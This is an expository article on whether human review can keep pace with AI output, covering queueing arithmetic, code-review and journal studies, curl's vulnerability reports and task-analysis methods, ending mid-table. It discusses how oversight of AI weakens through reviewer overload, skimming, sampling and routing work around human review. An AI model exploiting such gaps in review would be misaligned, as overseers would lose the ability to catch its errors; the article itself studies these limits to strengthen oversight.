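# Whether human review can keep pace with the output of AI systems

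## What a review stage is and what keeping pace requires

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces, or answers the system's requests, so that errors do not pass into use unnoticed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many companies promise it where no law requires it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define such oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. Langer and Sarah Sterz argue there that an overseer needs enough power over the system, a good enough view of the situation and suitable intentions. An overseer who meets all these conditions can still lack the time to review everything the system produces.

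Reviewers run short of time because AI tools can now produce work much faster than people can check it. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a commentary by the information management researchers Tate and Yang, describes tools that produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading and correcting. Software companies have the same problem. *New trend*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that directors of engineering began to say in early 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. An organisation can estimate in advance whether its reviewers can keep up, much as a call centre estimates how many staff it needs. The estimate starts from the review stage, which is a point in a workflow where a person must check an AI output, or answer an AI system's request, before or after it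 takes effect.

### Approving code and granting permission

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that writes code, runs commands and revises its work with little supervision. When it finishes a change, it usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, which shows a reviewer the lines added and removed. Many teams require someone other than the author to approve the request before it is merged. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a rule at Bashi AI, a London startup with a technical lead and two engineers. Every change to the main code was meant to have an approval from a second account and a passing run of the automated tests. Many changes went in without one or the other before 3 October 2026, but every merge from then on had both. One pull request, which Manji gives as close to the median for its kind, changed 922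 lines. In less than three weeks, 259 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, with a median of 6.5 for each day on which a reviewer approved anything.

It is harder to establish what each approval involved. One of the engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and made the decision. The other looked at the tests that the coding agent had written and checked for needless complexity. GitHub, where the reviews took place, records the account, version and time of each approval, but not what anyone read. In the final two weeks, 71 of the 263 merges into the main code had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, and Manji kept no record of which of these reflected a decision he had made. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026)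 explains that a team can also let its AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number, though this setting is off by default. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much reviewing people do.

Requests for permission are smaller units of review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or modifying a file. The agent stops and shows the proposed command, and the user allows or refuses it, often with little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that ask for a yes or no with no context, and others that show the raw command, which a technical user may be able to judge but other people usually cannot. The effect of even a short, readable command can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your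 Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code inside the script.

An agent does nothing while it waits for its operator to respond. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of five harnesses, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. In four of them, an unanswered request waited without limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

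The two cases differ in the size of the item under review. A pull request may take a good part of an hour to review, and a reviewer may receive several a day. A permission request takes seconds, and a developer may face hundreds. The size of the item also seems to affect how people treat it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This gap does not prove that users read plans more closely, since plans may contain more to object to. But because items can differ this much, the number of items reviewed has no fixed meaning until "item" is defined.

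### Before or after the action, all items or some

Both developers and operators in these cases review before the action, so a late answer delays the work. Review after the action causes no delay, but by then any error has taken effect. In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, Besanson (2026) writes that a check before an action can block it, whereas a check afterwards can only prevent the next one.

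Besanson also ties the acceptable delay to what he calls the reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo an action without mounting cost. In his example, an agent that wants to place an order of €50,000 or more must wait up to 600 seconds for a human operator to answer. If no answer comes, the system refuses the order, because letting unanswered orders through would remove supervision just when operators were busiest. Slow review therefore leads to lost or delayed work if an organisation refuses unanswered requests, and to unchecked actions if it lets them proceed. In the second case, its records may show no queue at all.

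A reviewer need not see every item. Langer and colleagues include an account by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in which monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples, and may be a standing duty or begin only when an affected person asks for it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring a human to read every line limits AI agents' output to what humans can review.

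The usual way around that ceiling is escalation, in which an AI system or an automatic filter handles most items and passes the rest to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of this kind the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the operator gets manual approval requests again.

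A company can also use escalation and sampling in sequence. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. After further automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. This may be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the filters rank the worst cases highest. But to find out how many faults the monitors missed, the company would need people to read transcripts drawn at random, including ones that no monitor flagged.

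### Arrivals, review time and utilisation

The arrival rate, written λ, is the average number of items that reach the review stage per unit of time. If a filter selects which items people see, λ includes only those items. Review time is the time a reviewer spends on one item, excluding the item's wait in the queue. Most records combine the two. A pull request that someone opens at nine and approves at four takes seven hours, but the reviewer may have spent only twelve minutes on it. Manji advises teams to record active review time separately from waiting time before they judge their capacity, and notes that his own data do not allow this separation.

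The backlog consists of the items that have arrived and still wait for a reviewer. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the reviewers' available time that arriving work takes up:

ρ = (arrival rate × average review time) ÷ reviewers' available time

Suppose that, on average, 50 items arrive each hour and each takes 6 minutes to review. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, which is all the time five reviewers have, so utilisation is exactly 1. Five reviewers would be enough if items arrived exactly 72 seconds apart and every review took exactly 6 minutes.

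If 40 items arrive in the first hour and 60 in the second, the average is still 50. But in the first hour the reviewers have a combined 60 minutes with nothing to do, and they cannot save those minutes for later. In the second hour they finish 50 items and leave ten. If 50 more arrive every hour after that, the ten-item backlog never clears. Further lulls waste capacity and further rushes add to the backlog, so over a long enough period it keeps growing even though average work matches average capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of workflows in which people check AI drafts, therefore requires utilisation to be strictly below 1. At 1 or above, waiting times grow without limit.

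A sixth reviewer lowers utilisation to 83% and could clear the ten leftover items in an hour. Queueing models can estimate how long items wait in the meantime, which depends on how irregular the arrivals and review times are. Utilisation also depends on how much of each hour reviewers can spend reviewing. If meetings, breaks and other duties leave each person 45 minutes an hour, six people supply only 270 minutes and fall behind, while seven supply 315 and run at 95% utilisation.

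### Falling behind by waiting and by skimming

When more work arrives than reviewers can do, items may wait longer. People notice the delay because they can count the items in the queue and see how long the oldest has waited, and because developers complain when their changes are stuck.

Reviewers can also keep the queue short by looking less closely, which leaves no backlog to count. Some of the reviewers Tate and Yang describe sometimes "let it go" because they cannot cope with the speed and volume. Measuring the effect of this requires the detection rate, the share of faulty items that reviewers catch, which differs from the share of items they reject. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so careful users might approve as many as careless ones. To measure detection, experimenters need to know in advance which items are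 faulty. Anthropic did this by slipping a clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of whom refused it.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices that anyone may send material to, writes the limit on review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items in a period, L the reviewer time that one item needs "at the required depth", and C the reviewer time available at that depth. (With irregular arrivals the inequality has to be strict, for the reason just given.) Naito presents the constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but its accounting of errors is useful whatever the exact numbers. If a share p of items is faulty and reviewers detect a share d of the faults, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). The organisation sees only the errors that reviewers catch.

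Suppose six reviewers receive 50 items an hour and spend 6 minutes on each, 4% of items are faulty, and the reviewers catch 80% of the faults. In ten hours 20 faulty items arrive, of which the reviewers catch 16 and miss 4. The volume then doubles, and the reviewers halve their review time to 3 minutes, which keeps utilisation at 83%. If the detection rate falls to 40%, the reviewers catch 16 of the 40 faulty items that now arrive in ten hours and miss 24. A manager who watches the queue and the number of errors caught sees no change except that output has doubled, while six times as many errors get through.

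Reviews can become slower and less thorough at the same time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects, covering 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the median time from the opening of a request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last. Yu and colleagues think it most likely that requests spent longer in the queue and received less active inspection. The data are only suggestive. They include no measure of the agents' code, and if the code improved over those months, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable. The study also had no way to observe how many problems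 reviewers detected, so the fall in comments does not show that they detected fewer.

Skimming is hard to detect. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. To check whether reviewers are within that limit, an organisation would track the age of the queue, the approvals per hour, how long reviewers spend on each item, and how many seeded errors (known faults placed in the stream as a test) they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or get more reviewers.

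Review capacity is the number of items per unit of time that reviewers can handle at a stated detection rate and within a stated delay. The six reviewers in the example can process 50 or 100 items an hour, and which number is their capacity depends on whether the deployment requires them to catch 80% of faults or only 40%. The delay matters just as much, because a flawless review that arrives twenty minutes after an action is too late if the action can be undone for only ten.

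Estimating whether people can keep pace requires knowing how long one review takes at the required depth, how much delay results from that time and the pattern in which work arrives, and how accurate reviewers remain as their load rises. These have to be estimated together because they affect each other. A team that shortens its reviews to reduce the delay will probably catch fewer faults, and some of the faults it misses will later create more work for the same people.

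## What has been measured where AI output meets human review

Software companies supply most of the evidence on what reviewers do when output rises, because their tools log every change, comment and approval. The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used data from Jellyfish, which measures engineering teams' work. The version the press described in October 2026 covers more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, from 2021 to March 2026. A revision of 14 November covers 655 firms, and its estimates may differ from the October figures.

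### More code and slower merging

Chen and Stratton dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measures of use and GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. They separated assistants, which help complete code that people mostly write, from agents, which write and submit code on their own. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a firm around its adoption with the change in other firms over the same months. This controls for anything that affected all firms alike, such as an industry slump, but not for other changes a firm made just as it adopted agents, such as a new output target.

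UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after firms adopted agents, their lines of code rose by 30% on average and their pull requests by 23%. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Yet the rate at which firms completed tasks or larger features did not change significantly, and neither did the size and complexity of those tasks. There may have been an increase too small to distinguish from chance. It may also be too early to see the full effect, as Chen and Stratton warn that many firms are still adjusting how they use agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

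The delay is larger than the growth in volume alone would suggest. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment. If headcount stayed constant, each reviewer received only about 8% more pull requests (1.23 ÷ 1.14). That increase could put reviewers who were already near full capacity well behind, but each request also seems to have needed more attention. The share that human reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Each time, the author has to correct the code and the reviewer has to look again, and the measured delay includes both. Some of the 49% is therefore time authors spent on corrections, which the published averages do not separate from time spent waiting for a reviewer.

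Comments per request rose by 35%, but this is weak evidence of closer human reading because AI may have written many of the added comments. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI review, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% counts every comment, and people had written all of them before, then human comments per request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). This calculation is crude because it combines an average effect with a figure for one month.

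An earlier version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In describing that version, Jellyfish also reported no significant increase in features shipped, but it said that pull requests moved faster and cycle times shrank, the opposite of the later result. The spread of agents may explain the reversal, because an assistant speeds up a person who is writing code, whereas an agent can submit work that no person has yet read. An organisation that used the earlier results to plan its review staff would have planned for too few reviewers.

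In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software. They studied developers on GitHub and estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and rises as it becomes easier to replace one with the other.

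A worked example shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let A be the AI's contribution and H the human contribution, both starting at 1. With equal weights, which are an assumption for the example, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling A while H stays the same raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited A raises it by only 26%, whereas doubling both A and H doubles it. The human stages in this estimate include deciding what to release and launching it, as well as review. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total use. If the cause is a lack of demand, faster review would not increase use.

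### Fewer changes read by a person

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

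He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size is uncertain, because the average effect of adoption ranges from 14% to 42% across their statistical methods and was not statistically significant under one of the strictest. The company-wide review figures have no comparison group, and they present them as descriptions of a trend, so these figures are weaker evidence of AI's effect than the output estimate.

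Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its initial level while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them had none.

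Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near 50%. In the same example, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to 65. That increase of two-thirds is not far above the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled their number of approvals without comment.

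This suggests that the amount of review with comments grew with the number of people and hardly at all with the amount of code. That comes close to measuring review capacity, but comments are an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to add, particularly after an AI reviewer has listed the problems.

Delays at the company fell overall while human review remained a bottleneck, so the overall figure alone could wrongly suggest that reviewers had caught up. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge, which is the time within which nine out of ten pull requests were finished. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, however, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because the share of merged pull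 requests that had such a review fell from a peak of 48% to 21%. He and colleagues write that the company kept pace by "routing work around human review".

He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision. In Chen and Stratton's data, by contrast, reviewers sent back far more requests. Two organisations can therefore report slower review for different reasons and need different remedies.

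People still review some code as often as they did before AI agents came into use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, which made up 17% of the total by the end of the period. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably cause it. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so their work got less human review than other contributors' even before they had agents.

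### What stable reversion rates can show

He and colleagues used reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, to check whether more faults were getting through with so many changes entering the code unread. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs.

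The revert figures are good evidence against the worst fear about unreviewed AI code, that it would break products so often and so visibly that teams would spend much of their time removing it. Teams quickly notice a change that stops customers from logging in, and reverting it is often the fastest fix. If failures like this had become several times more common per change, the revert figures would very probably have shown it.

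They are much weaker evidence about the detection rate. In Naito's accounting of errors, p × (1 − d) is the share of items that are faulty and pass review. Let r be the share of these missed faults that lead somebody to revert the change during the study. Leaving aside reverts for other reasons,

share of changes reverted = p × (1 − d) × r

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 80% of the faults, and half of the missed ones lead to a revert. Teams then revert 0.4% of changes. If the detection rate falls to 60%, twice as many faults get through. But if only a quarter of those missed faults lead to a revert, teams still revert 0.4% of changes.

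r might be low, or might fall, for ordinary reasons. Developers often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that is hard to maintain, may do no visible harm for years, and changes from the last months of the study had little time to cause any. Fewer people may also know the code well enough to trace a failure to the change that caused it. The other terms may have changed too. AI tools may have introduced fewer faults per change by 2026, and AI reviewers may have caught some that people missed. The flat revert rate comes from a company that added AI review as it cut human review, so it is weak evidence of what would happen at a company that only cut human review.

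In a second test, He and colleagues checked whether developers who merged a change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes than after other changes. But they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, and the two increases did not differ significantly. The developers were busier in general, with no sign that they were spending a larger share of their effort on repairs. The test would miss a fault that a colleague fixed, and it cannot show whether a fix concerned the change in question, because the data do not record which files each change touched.

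The number of failures can also rise while the share of changes reverted stays the same. If a company reverts the same share of 310 changes as it did of 100, it has about three times as many failures to handle. Customers experience the failures and are unlikely to care what share of changes caused them.

### Journals and vulnerability reports

A company can limit how much its own developers submit, but journals and open-source projects take submissions from strangers, who do little of the checking. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, in *More Versus Better* (2026), examined 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal they help edit. They used Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. Submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. The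 editors report in Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* that most of the increase came from lower-quality AI-generated text. Editors overwhelmingly rejected AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely invited resubmissions.

Desk rejection protects reviewers by shifting work to editors. Suppose a journal's submissions rise from 100 papers to 142, and an editor rejects all of the extra 42 after half an hour each. The reviewers' work is unchanged, but the editors, who are volunteers, spend 21 more hours, and the number of papers under review would not reflect that increase.

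The data from the journal are correlational. *AI is flooding peer review* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that papers with more AI text had weaker prose and did worse in review, but authors with weak papers may be the ones who lean most on AI. Rejection is also an imperfect measure of quality, since an editor who dislikes machine-sounding prose will reject more of it whatever the merits of the research. Pangram, whose detector the analysis depends on, supplied research credits and technical support. *In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) proposes other readings of the data and argues that AI is not the root of every problem in academic publishing. However, the rise in submissions does not depend on the detector, and people had to handle all of those submissions. Reviewers have changed their habits too, as more than 30% of the journal's reviews show some AI involvement.

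The records of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, show that good submissions can overload reviewers, just as the more familiar low-quality ones can. The project asks people to report security vulnerabilities and used to pay for valid reports. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* recounts that it received seven reports in sixteen hours in January 2026. None of the 20 it had received since the start of the year described a real vulnerability, though some contained bugs that took time to fix. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, had already tried several rules. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he required people to declare their use of AI, but that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some, but they could open new accounts. The project ended the payments on 1 February.

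In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025. The reports had also become much better, and the team confirmed 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI tools became common. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

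Better reports create more work after the first reading. At one report a day and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, the team has nearly five vulnerabilities a month to fix and announce. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg estimates that another 43% of reports earlier in the year described ordinary bugs, which adds about 13 bugs a month. More than half of all reports therefore lead to further work. A spam filter would not reduce this work, because the team wants these reports.

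The maintainers seem to have absorbed much of the load by working longer. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours. Overtime raises capacity for a while, so the queue and the quality of review look healthy until somebody falls ill or leaves. An organisation that records submissions and decisions but not hours will not see the overtime.

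In his weekly emails, Stenberg counted thirteen curl vulnerabilities awaiting announcement on 5 June 2026 and eighteen on 12 June. The team had already reviewed these reports and was holding the announcements for the next release of the software. The counts therefore show how fast confirmed vulnerabilities were accumulating, but they don't measure how long new reports waited for review.

### What else changed at the same time

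In each of these cases, people changed how they reviewed because of the extra volume, which limits how far the results apply to other organisations.

| Study or case | Comparison | Delay or quality | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, October version | Firms before and after adopting agents, against other firms | Delay: 49% longer to merge. Quality: share of requests sent back nearly doubled | More employees reviewed code; most firms used some AI review |
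| He and colleagues | Developers before and after adoption for output; company trends for review | Delay: longer for commented reviews. Quality: stable reverts | More reviewers, AI review, automatic approval of some changes |
| Gartenberg and colleagues | Papers with more and less AI text at one journal | Quality: editors' decisions and the prose itself | Reviewers began to use AI |
| curl | One project's counts over time | Quality: share of reports confirmed | Payments ended, the reporting platform changed, AI tools improved |

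Chen and Stratton's 49% is the delay that remained after firms had assigned more people to review. A company that adopts agents without adding reviewers would probably see a longer delay. Curl stopped paying for reports in the same months that better AI tools arrived. The end of payments may have driven away careless reporters, but the tools are more likely to be the main explanation, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. A project that still pays for reports may see different results.

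Both software studies measured elapsed time, which includes waiting, so neither shows how much time people spent reviewing. A team would have to know that to work out how many reviewers it needs.

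## Task analysis: predicting how long one review takes

A team that already reviews AI output can time its reviewers, but one still deciding whether to deploy a system has to predict how long a review will take. It can do this with task analysis, in which an analyst breaks the job into steps small and common enough that researchers have already timed them, then works out the total time. The method once predicted very well how long telephone operators' work would take, but reviewing AI output has only some of the features that made this possible.

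### Goals, operators, methods and selection rules

The best-known form of task analysis for computer work is GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell set out in 1983. John and Kieras (1994) explain the terms in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques* with the example of a person editing text. The goal might be to delete a phrase. Operators are the actions available, such as moving the mouse or pressing a key. A method is a sequence of operators that achieves the goal. One method is to mark the whole phrase and delete it, and another is to press delete once for every character. A selection rule determines which method the user chooses, for example marking the phrase if it has more than eight characters.

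The analyst decides how finely to divide the work. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL* (Kieras, 1996) recommends treating a complex process such as reading as a black box. The model includes when and why the user reads, with a placeholder for the reading itself. This works well for comparing menu designs, because the user's reading is much the same in each. But reading may be most of the work in a review, so the analyst needs a realistic estimate of how long it takes.

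The simplest version of GOMS is the keystroke-level model. The analyst chooses one scenario, writes down every action in order and adds up standard times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives these values:

| Step | Standard time | Range or note |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key | 0.28 s | 0.12 s for an expert typist, 1.2 s for someone new to the keyboard |
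| Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 s | 0.8 to 1.5 s |
| Press or release the mouse button | 0.1 s | A click takes 0.2 s |
| Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s | |
| Routine mental act | 1.2 s | 0.6 to 1.35 s |
| Wait for the system | Set by the analyst | Only time that the user cannot fill with another step |

One of Kieras's examples is deleting a file by dragging its icon to the trash can. The user points three times and presses and releases the button once, which takes 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.5 seconds. An experienced user also has to decide to delete the file and find its icon. These two mental acts bring the total to 5.9 seconds. A new user who looks for every item and checks every result performs seven mental acts, which brings the total to 11.9 seconds at the standard times, though Kieras prints 12.6. Both users make the same hand movements, so the difference comes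 from the number of mental acts.

Kieras says the hardest part of the method is deciding how many mental acts to include and where. The standard 1.2 seconds for a mental act covers things like remembering a file name or finding a button, and he excludes long problem-solving. If two designs require different kinds of thinking, he suggests imagining that the user already has the answers on a yellow pad. The analyst then models only how the user enters the answers, and can time the thinking separately. For reviews, standard times can likewise cover opening files, clicking and typing, but someone has to measure how long the judgement takes.

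### Steps that overlap

The keystroke-level model assumes that people finish one step before they start the next, but skilled workers often overlap steps. In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) filmed a telephone operator charging a call to a customer's calling card. The separate activities add up to 17.85 seconds, but the call took 13 seconds because the operator did some of them at the same time. Operators learn, for instance, to type the card number while the customer is still saying it.

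Gray and colleagues therefore used a version called CPM-GOMS. CPM stands both for cognitive, perceptual and motor, the three kinds of step in the model, and for critical path method, a project management technique. The steps are very small, such as deciding to look at something (0.05 seconds), moving the eyes to a known place (0.18 seconds) and taking in a short word or code (0.29 seconds). One step has to wait for another if both need the same resource, such as the right hand, or if it needs information that the other supplies. All other steps can overlap. The predicted time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. Steps outside this chain have slack, so making them faster saves no time.

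Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds reading a request while the supporting file takes 6 seconds to load in the background. A faster server would not shorten the review. If the file starts to load only after the reviewer has read the request and clicked a link, a faster server could save up to 6 seconds.

Overlap probably matters less in reviewing than in telephone work, because a reviewer needs the same eyes and attention for both the request and the evidence. CPM-GOMS can also predict times that are too short. John and Kieras applied it to highlighting a phrase in a text editor and got 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 from the keystroke-level model. The lower figure is for a user so practised that they almost never pause to think. In 1994 they considered how to model complex decisions in CPM-GOMS an open research problem, and advised using the method only where obvious cues determine what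 the user does next.

### Project Ernestine

The strongest evidence for this kind of prediction comes from the telephone study. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when a customer dialled 0, connected collect, calling-card and other calls that needed help, and recorded who should pay. NYNEX, the parent company, estimated that each second saved on the average call was worth $3 million a year.

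The new workstation looked faster because it displayed a full screen of information 0.88 seconds sooner, according to its manufacturer, and most types of call needed fewer keystrokes. A simple calculation multiplied the number of keystrokes saved by 0.28 seconds and added the gain in display time. Gray and colleagues report that this calculation, weighted by how common each type of call was, predicted that calls would be 4.1 seconds (18.6%) shorter.

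The listed steps cannot produce such a large saving if each call displays one full screen. No call lost more than four keystrokes, so no call could save more than 0.88 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.0 seconds, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The unweighted figure of 5.2% fits the listed steps. With either figure, the calculation predicted that the new workstation would be faster.

Gray and colleagues built the CPM-GOMS models by writing a script for a typical call of each type and having people place these calls to experienced operators on the old workstation. They filmed the operators, chose one call of each type as a benchmark, and used the films to draw up a schedule of every step. They then adapted each schedule to the new workstation using the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. This gave them 30 models, for 15 types of call on two workstations.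 Weighted by how common each type was, the models predicted that the average call would take 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

Meanwhile, the company ran a four-month trial with real customers. It chose 24 of the 54 operators who had volunteered to use the new workstation, and matched each with an operator on the old one who had similar call times and shifts. Before the trial, the groups' average times differed by only 0.09 seconds. All the operators had at least two years' experience, and those on the old workstation did not know they were in a study. The company's existing database supplied the times of 78,240 calls, one in every ten. The analysis used 72,390 of these. It left out an operator who changed jobs during the trial, along with the matched colleague. It also left out five of the 20 types of call, mostly because they had too few calls or an unusual spread of times.

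Over the four months, calls on the new workstation took 6% longer. Part of the gap came from people still learning to use it, since the gap was largest in the first month and showed no clear trend afterwards. Gray and colleagues therefore compared their models with the last three months only. Weighted by type of call, calls on the new workstation took 0.65 seconds (3.4%) longer. This would have cost almost $2 million a year, and NYNEX decided not to buy the workstation.

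The models also explained the result. An operator needs only the first line on the screen to greet the customer. The new workstation finished the full screen sooner than the old one but displayed that first line 0.57 seconds later, which delayed every call. Removing many of the keystrokes saved no time, because operators had pressed those keys while the customer was talking. In some calls, the new procedure moved a keystroke from the beginning, where the operator had time to spare, to the end, where it made the call longer.

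A match to within 0.02 seconds must be partly luck. In the last three months of the trial, the new workstation's disadvantage varied from 2.4% to 5.2%, while the models predicted between 3.1% and 4.2%. Predictions for single types of call were much less accurate. Six of the 15 benchmark calls differed from the real average for their type by more than 20%, as did the models' predictions for eight of the 15 types. Some were too long and others too short, so the errors largely cancelled in the average. The models still correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types.

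Total time matters more for estimating review capacity than the difference between two workstations does. The models also predicted total time well, with weighted call times about 4% too short on both workstations. But they did not predict the length of the conversation, which was taken directly from the films and made up 64% of the critical path on average, against 6% for keying and 5% for reading the screen. The totals were accurate largely because the staged conversations were about as long overall as real ones. An analyst who wants equally accurate totals for reviews would have to record people judging typical items, and could then calculate the rest.

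### Random times and branches

Telephone calls of the same type varied widely in length, mainly because customers differed. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual times typically lie from the average, ranged from 37% to 105% of the average for the type. A single schedule gives only one time, while task-network simulation also gives the spread. The analyst draws the job as a network of tasks and assigns a range of possible times to each task and a probability to each possible branch. A computer then runs through the network thousands of times, drawing times and branches at random, to produce a distribution of total times.

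The Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, or IMPRINT, is an established program for this. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *ARL software integrates human factors into system design*, it helps the US military examine how soldiers would work with planned equipment before buying it. Hunn and Heuckeroth (2006) used it to model an unmanned aircraft in *A Shadow Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT)*. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes the program's option for estimating how heavily tasks load a person's sight, hearing, thought and movement. IMPRINT's inputs may be measurements or experienced people's estimates, and running the simulation many times does not make those estimates more accurate.

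A small network needs no special software. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle returns, and the agent asks a person to approve certain refunds. The reviewer reads the request, opens the order record and the customer's message, compares them with the request, decides, and records the decision with a short note. The answer is clear in four cases out of five, and in the rest the reviewer has to look further before deciding. All the durations and probabilities below are illustrative.

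| Step | How often | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
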